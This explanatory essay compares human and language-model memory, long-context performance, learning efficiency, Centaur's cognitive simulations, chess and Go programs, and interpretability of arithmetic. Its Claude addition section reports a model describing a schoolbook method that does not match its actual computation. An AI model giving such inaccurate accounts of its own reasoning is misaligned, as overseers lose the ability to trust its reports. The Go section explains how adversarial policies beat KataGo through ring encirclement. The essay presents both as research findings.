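Memory is harder to measure than reading speed, because no single test can cover everything a person knows. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, compared what people took in with what they could later recall or recognise. He collected experiments in which people had read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then taken a test minutes or days afterwards. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could lead to a right answer. People who had never seen the material often took the tests too, which showed how many answers guessing alone would get right.

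Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reports that people retained close to two bits a second, whatever the material. Someone who did this for 16 hours a day (57,600 seconds) over 70 years would take in

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 3 billion bits.

People also forget. Landauer's various methods, some of which allowed for this, all gave roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

Knowledge of a language makes up only a small part of that. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated it at 12.5 million bits for an adult English speaker, nearly all of it word meanings. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each with a position in a 300-dimensional space of meanings, at one bit per dimension. Syntax needs only about 700 bits. The total is very rough because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning is.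 Their lower and upper bounds are about 0.8 million and 41 million bits.

### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to help with prediction and so can be learned only by rote. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possible tokens, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how much shorter a description of the strings could be made using the model.

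As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a trillion weights would then hold

3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits = 450 gigabytes,

which is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person.

This comparison extrapolates by a factor of 50,000, from the 20 million weights of the largest model in these capacity experiments to a trillion. The number of bits stored per weight also depends on the material. Earlier work with invented facts found about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when small models had to memorise random labels. But Morris and colleagues regarded their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible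 weights.

A more serious problem is that the two numbers measure different things. Morris and colleagues filled their models until nothing more would fit, but nobody has tested a person's capacity this way. When a critic challenged Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, he titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Comparing capacities would require counting synapses, and Mollica and Piantadosi cite an upper bound of 10<sup>13</sup> bits from such a count, nearly three times the figure for the trillion-weight model. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage.

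Language models don't use their capacity to store text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it has to keep mostly what many texts have in common. In the experiments with real text, models began to learn general patterns once they had no room left for individual passages.

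Large models can store far more facts than anyone could learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, if it saw each fact 100 times in training.

### Four chunks and a million tokens

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can keep about seven items in mind for a short time. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks to someone who has heard of the FBI and the CIA, and six to someone who hasn't.

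GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of 1.05 million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of *War and Peace* as about 753,000 tokens, so the whole novel fits with nearly 300,000 tokens left. A person reading at Brysbaert's average speed for fiction would need 36 hours to read it.

The ratio of a million tokens to four chunks, 250,000, means very little. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* describes Cowan's theory, in which working memory is whatever is most active in long-term memory at the moment. One of the four chunks might be a chess opening that the player has studied for years. A context window is more like a desk with the papers for a job spread out on it. A person at a desk has to look for the right page, whereas a transformer can in principle draw on every token in the window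 each time it produces a new one.

### What happens as the window fills

A model that accepts a long text can't necessarily find a given fact in it. In the oldest test of this ability, the model must report a fact from one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long, unrelated text. The best models now almost always find it, so researchers have moved on to harder tests.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the model reads where balls are hidden under cups, followed by a long list of swaps, and must work out where the balls end up. In another, it tracks the number of coins in many piles as the text describes additions, removals and exchanges. Neither task requires much memory, since only the current positions or totals matter, but one missed step can make the answer wrong.

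With 512,000 tokens of context, leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored almost perfectly on recall tests, but often did no better than a crude guessing strategy on the tasks involving cups, coins and a simulated stock exchange. Other models' scores on some of the new tasks fell by as much as 80% as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

As Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems would suggest, models have to write out the steps of tasks like these. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models about 16,000 tokens to do so, and one model was still listing swaps when it ran out of space at number 817. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens helped little. They also told the models not to solve the tasks with code. A patient person could get every answer right, and an agent allowed to write a short program probably could too. The results therefore show a weakness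 in how models use their context unaided, which matters most in work that is hard to turn into a program.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on a wider range of tasks, including finding passages, answering questions about code and remembering long conversations, at lengths up to a million tokens. Scores covering all lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than scores covering lengths up to 128,000, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Each score is an average that includes shorter inputs, although longer ones count more, so performance at exactly a million tokens is usually worse than the million-token score. Huang and colleagues also cut the middle out of any text too long for a model's window, so part of the decline comes from text the model never received.

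The same model could remain accurate at one task while getting much worse at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 50 points at retrieving passages but still scored 98 at learning from a long list of labelled examples how to sort new ones.

Other tests found similar declines with different designs. On *CorpusQA* (2026), where the answer depends on a whole collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens of documents and 51 with a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no decline. Much of the loss came from made-up answers to questions about things that did not appear in the documents. Most models were more likely to make up such answers when the documents were longer. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%.

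### Looking things up

People use an index to find things in a long book, and models can search long documents in a similar way. Belcak and colleagues saved long inputs as files instead of pasting them into the context window, and let the model search and read parts of them with ordinary commands. They tested this on seven sets of long-document tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 40 points higher than when the models read everything at once. As the documents grew longer, the amount of text that passed through the window stayed roughly the same, so most questions apparently needed only a small part of the material.

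They also tested long jobs such as fixing software bugs, where the record of past actions fills the context window. Whenever the record reached a set length, the model wrote a summary and started again with only the task and the summary. In the most extreme version, it did this after every action. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved 70.2% of the problems on a standard programming test, compared with 70.0% when it kept the full record, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. The context typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

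A summary always loses something. Belcak and colleagues described an agent that tosses coins for hours and must then report the result of one particular toss. No short summary can contain every result, but a complete log on disk can, and the agent can find the right toss if it is able to search the log. Short contexts also save money. On the three open-weight models they measured, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

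Searching works less well when every part of a text matters a little. No single page of a novel answers a question about its tone, and the evidence in Yen and colleagues' forecasting tasks is also spread over the whole input.

Search tools also give a model access to information outside its weights, such as yesterday's news, a company's private files, or facts too rare for it to have learned reliably in training. The model can quote the page it found, and a reader can check the quote. The size of the model's memory therefore matters much less for looking up a single fact, just as a doctor with a good reference book doesn't need to remember every dose.

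### Reaching a fact and using it

Finding the right page doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model that checks prescriptions might find a list of dangerous drug combinations and a patient's record that includes one of the listed drugs, but still fail to connect the two.

Some experiments isolate this step by putting the relevant evidence in the model's context. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models given such evidence judged whether claims were true. Average accuracy was typically lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, although two Qwen models dipped at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as the context grew, even when retrieval was perfect.

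Huang and colleagues found a similar gap when they ranked their models separately on basic operations, such as finding and combining facts, and on practical work. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 came third on basic operations and twelfth on practical work, while Kimi K2.6 came eighteenth and sixth, respectively.

#### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact stored in its own weights. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of about a thousand celebrities, then gave it the parents' names and asked for their famous children. It answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a parent and 33% when asked for the child. To rule out other explanations, they trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person directed a certain film. The models could complete the sentence in the order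 they had seen, but when given the film and asked for its director, they did no better than chance.

People, too, find some things easier to recall in one direction, such as the alphabet, which is harder to recite backwards. But someone who learns that Anna is Tom's mother doesn't normally have to learn separately that Tom is Anna's son.

The reversal curse comes from learning to predict text in one direction. Even in 2023, models had little trouble with the reverse question when "A is B" was in the context window. Researchers later reduced the problem by adding reversed or reworded versions of the same facts to the training text. Search tools avoid it for public facts, since a page about Anna's son is as easy to find as one about Tom's mother. The percentages for GPT-4 don't show how the models of 2026 perform. Models still tend to store a fact in the form in which it appeared, which matters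 mainly for obscure facts that appeared in only one form.

### Why have such well-read systems discovered so little?

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other described Raynaud's syndrome, in which poor circulation turns fingers cold and white. Swanson had done no experiments, but after reading both groups he suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. A clinical trial later gave his idea some support.

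Language models have been trained on text from both sides of a huge number of such gaps. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the models had not made discoveries of this kind, when even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would surely have noticed something.

The reversal curse suggests that part of the answer is that a fact in the weights influences a model only when the text at hand brings it up. Training teaches a model to predict a paper on fish oil and a paper on fingers, but doesn't require it to combine the two. Someone who asks about them together has already made half of the discovery by suspecting a link between them.

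Checking every possible pair of findings takes a lot of computation. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens about each, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, which would take one copy about 300,000 years at 50 tokens a second. A million copies could finish in four months, so checking them all is possible in principle. But if the copies wrongly judged one pair in a thousand to be promising, scientists would have 500 million false leads to test. Part of Swanson's achievement was recognising which connection was worth testing.

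Mathematical results from 2026 weaken the strongest version of the objection, which is that a system trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. The disproof connected with Erdős's unit-distance problem was new, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution would be a much more famous example if it holds up.

However, both results answer questions mathematicians had already asked, whereas Patel's puzzle was about connections nobody had thought to look for. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because proofs are easy to check. A model can produce thousands of failed attempts, and a program or a referee can discard them. In medicine or chemistry, every promising idea needs an experiment, and when researchers supply both the question and the data, it is hard to tell how much of a discovery to credit to the model. The puzzle has therefore narrowed from why models discover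 nothing to why they so rarely choose the question themselves. Part of the reason may be that few people have paid for them to try.

### Learning from less

By early adolescence, a child may have heard up to about 100 million words. The 15 trillion tokens in Morris and colleagues' example are about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. A person reading without a break at Brysbaert's average speed for non-fiction would need about 90,000 years to read that many words. Newer training sets run to tens of trillions of tokens.

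This makes people look far more efficient, but people and models do not end up with the same knowledge. A model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, none of which a child learns from 100 million words. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition, makes the comparison fairer by limiting models to that amount of text. Its best entries have come close to much larger models on tests of grammar but learn far less about the world, so a large part of the extra text goes toward broader knowledge.

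A teenager can follow an argument or learn the rules of a new game far better than a model trained on the same number of words. One explanation is that people start with brains that evolution has prepared for learning, and that they can choose what to look at, ask questions and try things out. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes. They explain the difference better than the common suggestion that children learn more because they also see, hear and touch. A child's eyes alone supply more raw data than any language model receives, but most of it repeats what the eye saw a moment earlier, and children who are born blind still learn to speak.

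#### After training

A person learns from every working day, while a released model has fixed weights and by default starts every conversation with the same knowledge. Developers can train it further on new material, but this may damage its existing knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They therefore release updated versions from time to time instead of adjusting the weights after each conversation.

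Within a conversation, a model can learn from what is in its context window. Gemini's score of 98 at sorting new examples shows that this works well for simple categories. Yen and colleagues tested harder tasks, such as using long records of a chess player's past games to predict the player's next move in a position new to that player. Most models failed to benefit from longer records. The stronger models sometimes improved with moderately longer records, but their performance declined as the records grew further.

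Some models inferred rules from too few examples. In a task about market prices, the answer equalled the last number in the data in two of the examples, and gpt-oss-120B treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input. Reasoning models generally did no better than the same models before post-training, and some did much worse.

Agents can also keep notes in files and reread them later, as Belcak and colleagues' models did with their summaries. Such an agent is like a patient who can no longer form lasting memories but keeps a careful diary. The diary may be enough to finish a project, but it is less useful for passing on a skill, because anyone who has learned to ride a bicycle knows more about it than they could write down.

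### Sharing by averaging

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers sharing the greatest advantage of digital minds. In the abstract of a 2023 lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, he wrote that thousands of identical agents can look at thousands of different sets of data and combine what they learn by averaging it. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that brain and dies with it. People can pass on what they know only when others imitate what they say and do, and Hinton called education "a slow and painful process".

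Every copy begins with the same weights. Each one processes its own data and computes a change to each weight, which engineers call the gradient. The copies then average their changes and all apply the result. If a weight is 0.50 and three copies compute changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average is +0.02, and the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Companies already train large models this way, spreading the data over thousands of chips.

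In an interview that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. By that count, one exchange is equal to

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 100 = 10 billion sentences.

This exaggerates the difference, because most of the trillion bits are not news. Suppose that 10,000 copies each study a different book of 75,000 words. At Zheng and Meister's five bits a word, the books contain

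10,000 × 75,000 × 5 = 3.75 billion bits,

so an exchange of a trillion bits carries at most 0.4% as much new information from the books as its size suggests.

The time saved is a better measure. At 160 words a minute, a person would need almost nine years to read the 10,000 books aloud to somebody else without stopping. If the copies of the model store each proposed change as a 16-bit number, the changes to a trillion weights come to 16 trillion bits. A fast data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second can send them in 40 seconds. A single pass over a book leaves only a faint trace in the weights, so the copies might need 1,000 rounds. Those rounds would take about 11 hours of communication, which is roughly 7,000 times faster than reading aloud. The calculation leaves out the computing between rounds, which often takes longer than the communication, and the fact that thousands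 of people could listen to the same reader.

Copies can share what they have learned by averaging their weights only if they have the same design and closely related weights, because a given weight must do the same job in each copy. Two models that started from different random weights will usually have divided the work between their parts differently, so their average is likely to be useless. Different models can still learn from each other's written answers, but this is the slow imitation Hinton describes, although machines do it faster than people.

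The copies also have to be in training to share what they learn through their weights. Ten thousand copies of a chatbot talking to ten thousand customers don't learn from one another, because their weights don't change. The company would have to collect the conversations, with the customers' permission, and use them to train the next version. Copies in use can share what they find only by writing it down for one another, as people do.

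## Laboratory comparisons of ways of thinking

A person and a model can get the same score on a test in very different ways, and either can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. For example, an English speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows English grammar.

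### Fair tests

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that researchers often forget this distinction when they test machines. For example, an image-recognition program may confidently label a picture as a robin when people see only television static. The program's way of seeing may seem inhuman because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "static", while people can describe the picture in any words they like. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine would pick, most of them chose the machine's label more often than chance. Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or designing a suitable version of the task for each.

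Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in a test of grammar. Earlier researchers had reported that people did better than language models on sentences nested inside other sentences, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had.

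In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two ways of underrating a model. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when it failed because the question was confusing or it had too little room to write out the steps. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. Tests designed for people can also make a model seem more capable than it is, because it may have seen the questions in training or found a shortcut that no person would use.

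*CogBattery* (2026) gave models and people the same short tests of memory and attention. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but correctly reversed three digits 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Someone who can repeat nine digits can normally reverse three, so the models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's. However, the digits were still in the models' input while they answered, so the forward test measured memory in people but copying in models.

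Even when models and people play by identical rules, they may do well for different reasons. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and 67 people played 150 rounds of a game against a computer opponent. The player, as an employee, chose whether to work or shirk, and the computer, as the employer, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as the people, and most other models did worse. Those models improved a great deal when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 points, but its predictions were less accurate than random guesses, so better insight into the opponent can't explain the gain. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped by making the models less repetitive.

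### Centaur: human choices without human limits

Centaur is the largest attempt to make a model behave like a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on the records of 160 psychological experiments, rewritten as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Binz and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took five days on a single chip.

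They then tested Centaur on participants whose choices it had not seen. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, plain Llama 0.58, and a collection of psychologists' own models, each built for one kind of task, 0.56. These can be turned back into typical probabilities:

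e<sup>−0.44</sup> ≈ 0.64 for Centaur, and e<sup>−0.56</sup> ≈ 0.57 for the psychologists' models.

The improvement is moderate, but Centaur achieved it in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model for comparison. Centaur also predicted people's choices well in a version of a well-known experiment that replaced spaceships flying to distant planets with magic carpets, although this version was not in its training data. Its predictions also remained good when a third slot machine was added to a game with two. Training on narrow material can have unexpected effects elsewhere, but Centaur remained about as good as Llama on standard tests.

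#### The same choices by another route

The spaceship experiment shows how hard it is to infer a player's method from their choices. The player picks one of two ships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other, and the planets differ in how much treasure they yield. Suppose ship A makes a rare trip to B's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick A again, while one who thinks about the routes will pick B, because B usually goes to that planet. Some people do the first, some do the second, and many mix the two.

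Binz and colleagues had Centaur play repeatedly on its own, feeding its choices back into it. The runs produced both kinds of player, and mixtures of the two, in roughly the same proportions as among people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to go. It might have learned such a mechanism, or it might have learned only to imitate the choices of people who have one. The match in proportions is consistent with either explanation.

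The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for situations in which an AI model said to simulate the human mind would behave differently from a person. In O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, a news report for Science, Bowers called the model "absurd". His team found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. O'Grady wrote that it could also be prompted to respond in one millisecond, which is about as long as a single nerve impulse lasts and too short for a person even to see the signal.

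The model can recall the digits because everything in its context window remains available to it. The team's reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought, that nobody had tested it severely, and that successful prediction isn't explanation. A severe test is one that a wrong claim would probably fail. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies this standard to image recognition, where researchers often assume that the model that best predicts human responses works most like a person. Predicting better than a rival model is weak evidence for that, because both models may work differently from a person.

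Binz and colleagues had tested response times themselves and got a different result. Under Hick's law, people should be slower on a choice to which Centaur assigns 50–50 odds, with one bit of uncertainty, than on one to which it assigns 90–10 odds, with 0.47 bits. Across nearly 4 million responses, a statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the psychologists' models. Both figures include variation that arises because some people are slower than others, which the analysis allows for separately, so the difference between the figures matters more than the totals.

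The two findings are compatible because a model can predict human delays without sharing their causes. Centaur can predict which of two decisions will take a person longer, even though it has no clock or muscles to slow its own answers.

#### Taking the instructions away

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task description at all. It used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best, and either removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Given the order to output J, Centaur continued to predict the original participants' choices and still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With only the list of past choices, it beat them on two.

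This is good evidence that Centaur doesn't follow instructions as a participant would, but weaker evidence that it understands nothing. The text describing each round still included which button the person had pressed and how many points it earned, and anyone could work out much of the task from that. Past choices are also a legitimate clue, since people tend to repeat themselves or alternate. Centaur did best with the full, correct text in every task, so it made some use of the instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the wider programme was "not refuted", but that the burden of proof had shifted.

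How serious the criticisms are depends on what Centaur is used for. Musslick (2025) compares it with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulator of participants doesn't need human mechanisms either, but it does need to behave as people do in experiments, including ones nobody has run yet. By that standard, Centaur is useful for planning a study similar to those it learned from. It is risky for predicting what people would do under strange conditions, because a model that works differently from people may match them in familiar cases but not in unfamiliar ones.

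### Lessons from chess and defeats at Go

Board games make unfamiliar thinking easier to study because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. If it uses ideas that people lack, researchers should be able to find some of them.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along several possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity along the line it preferred with its activity along the lines it rejected. They treated a concept as a direction **v** in that activity and searched for directions that satisfied

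**v** · **z**<sub>preferred</sub> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>rejected</sub>

at each step, where **z** is the list of numbers that describes the network's state. In other words, the preferred line had to contain more of the concept than the rejected ones.

Many such directions correspond to concepts every strong player knows. To find new ones, the researchers kept the directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

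In a study, four top grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and solved a new set. All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra solution. The study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, grandmasters at this level have studied chess for most of their lives, so any quick improvement is surprising.

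The lines often combined familiar ideas in ways that human principles advise against, such as giving up a valuable piece for a slow positional advantage. These combinations are alien in the sense that people had not thought of them, but the grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn them. The study could not have found concepts beyond human understanding, because a concept that no student could learn would have failed the teachability test before any grandmaster saw it.

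*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made since 1950. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo defeated the world's best players. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before.

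#### How superhuman programs lost

The same kind of program can also have a weakness that no strong human player would have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, then among the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

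In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group with no empty points next to it comes off the board. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger many moves in advance. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large group and the game.

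Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The weakness was therefore a general misjudgement about rings that people could exploit without superhuman precision.

The developers responded by training KataGo on positions of this kind. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, over many rounds. In the other, they replaced the network with a transformer, in case the blind spot came from the older design, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against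 the repeatedly trained one and 78% against the transformer. Most of the successful attacks still used some kind of ring.

These results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern particular programs. They show that a program can play far above the human level and still make an elementary mistake, so success at one task does not reliably predict success at a slightly different one. A person who played at that level would almost certainly be able to count the empty points around a group.

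But Firestone's standard of fairness makes the gap look smaller. The attackers could practise repeatedly against a frozen copy that never learned from losing. Nobody can do this to a human champion, who would change tactics after the first or second defeat. People might have exploitable blind spots too if someone could replay the same moment of their lives a million times. Visual illusions are a mild example, since they work on nearly everyone and keep working after they are explained.

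### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can observe a model's internal activity far more completely than a living brain's. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then changed some features in the real model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

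"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two main paths that run at the same time. One path estimates the sum from the rough size of the two numbers and gets something near 92. The other uses only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

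When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing they found in the model matched that description. Claude learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever means helped it predict the right number. The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete, because the substitute reproduces only part of the model's computation. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

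#### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three smaller open models represent the numbers themselves. They found that the internal pattern for a number *a* is close to a combination of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first part grows steadily with the number, and the others move around circles. Together they trace a helix, like the thread of a screw. On the circle with *T* = 10, every increase of 10 is one full turn, so 6, 16 and 36 lie at the same angle.

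Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle with *T* = 10, 36 is 3.6 turns, which ends up at 0.6 of a turn, and 59 ends up at 0.9:

0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 turns, which ends up at 0.5 of a turn, so the last digit is 5.

On the circle with *T* = 100, the same sum gives 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, or 95. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activity with the nearest point on a fitted helix, the models could still do most of the sums, so the helix plays a part in the addition. It is less clear exactly how the models combine the angles.

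The two studies examined different models with different methods, but their results overlap. The circle in the helix that repeats every 10 represents a number's last digit and ignores its size, as one of Claude's paths does. The steadily growing part of the helix represents the size.

#### Do people know how they think?

Claude's explanation was false, but people also give false explanations of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choice by the knit or feel of the material. When asked, nearly all of them denied that the position could have mattered.

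The human brain also has separate paths for approximate size and exact answers. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient who could no longer do exact arithmetic after brain damage but could still judge approximate size. He could not tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong, but he rejected 2 + 2 = 9 at once.

Adults who work out 36 + 59 in their heads usually carry the 1, and sums that need carrying take them longer. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts fairly accurately when they attend to each step, and otherwise make plausible guesses. For example, a person can describe how they did a long sum but not how they recognised their mother's face.

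By this comparison, a model that answers a sum immediately is like a person who recognizes a face without deliberate thought. If the model writes out the column addition instead, the carried 1 becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token, and can influence the result. A written chain of thought can still omit things that affected the answer, but it is better evidence of how the model reached that answer than an explanation made up afterwards.

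The practical difference between people and models is how much of their thinking is hidden. The steps a person can't report are mostly quick ones that take half a second or less. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer problems that would take a person minutes. If it describes how it reached those answers no better than Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it did addition, its account can't be trusted even for problems that would take a person minutes of reasoning.

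### Do different networks arrive at the same picture?

The models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study came from different developers, but all of them arranged numbers on a helix. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such agreement is typical, and that networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and good models of either would have to reconstruct the same objects. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced AI might be less alien than its origin suggests, because there would be only one good way to represent the world.

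To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give pictures to the first and their captions to the second. In one method, for each picture, they list the 10 others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same for the captions in the language model, and count how many of the 10 are on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two matches out of 10.

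#### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. One reason is width, the number of values (*d*) in each representation. With *n* examples, many measures give unrelated representations a score that grows with *d*/*n*, because longer lists of numbers have more chances to agree by accident. In their data, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

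Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models will look better by chance alone.

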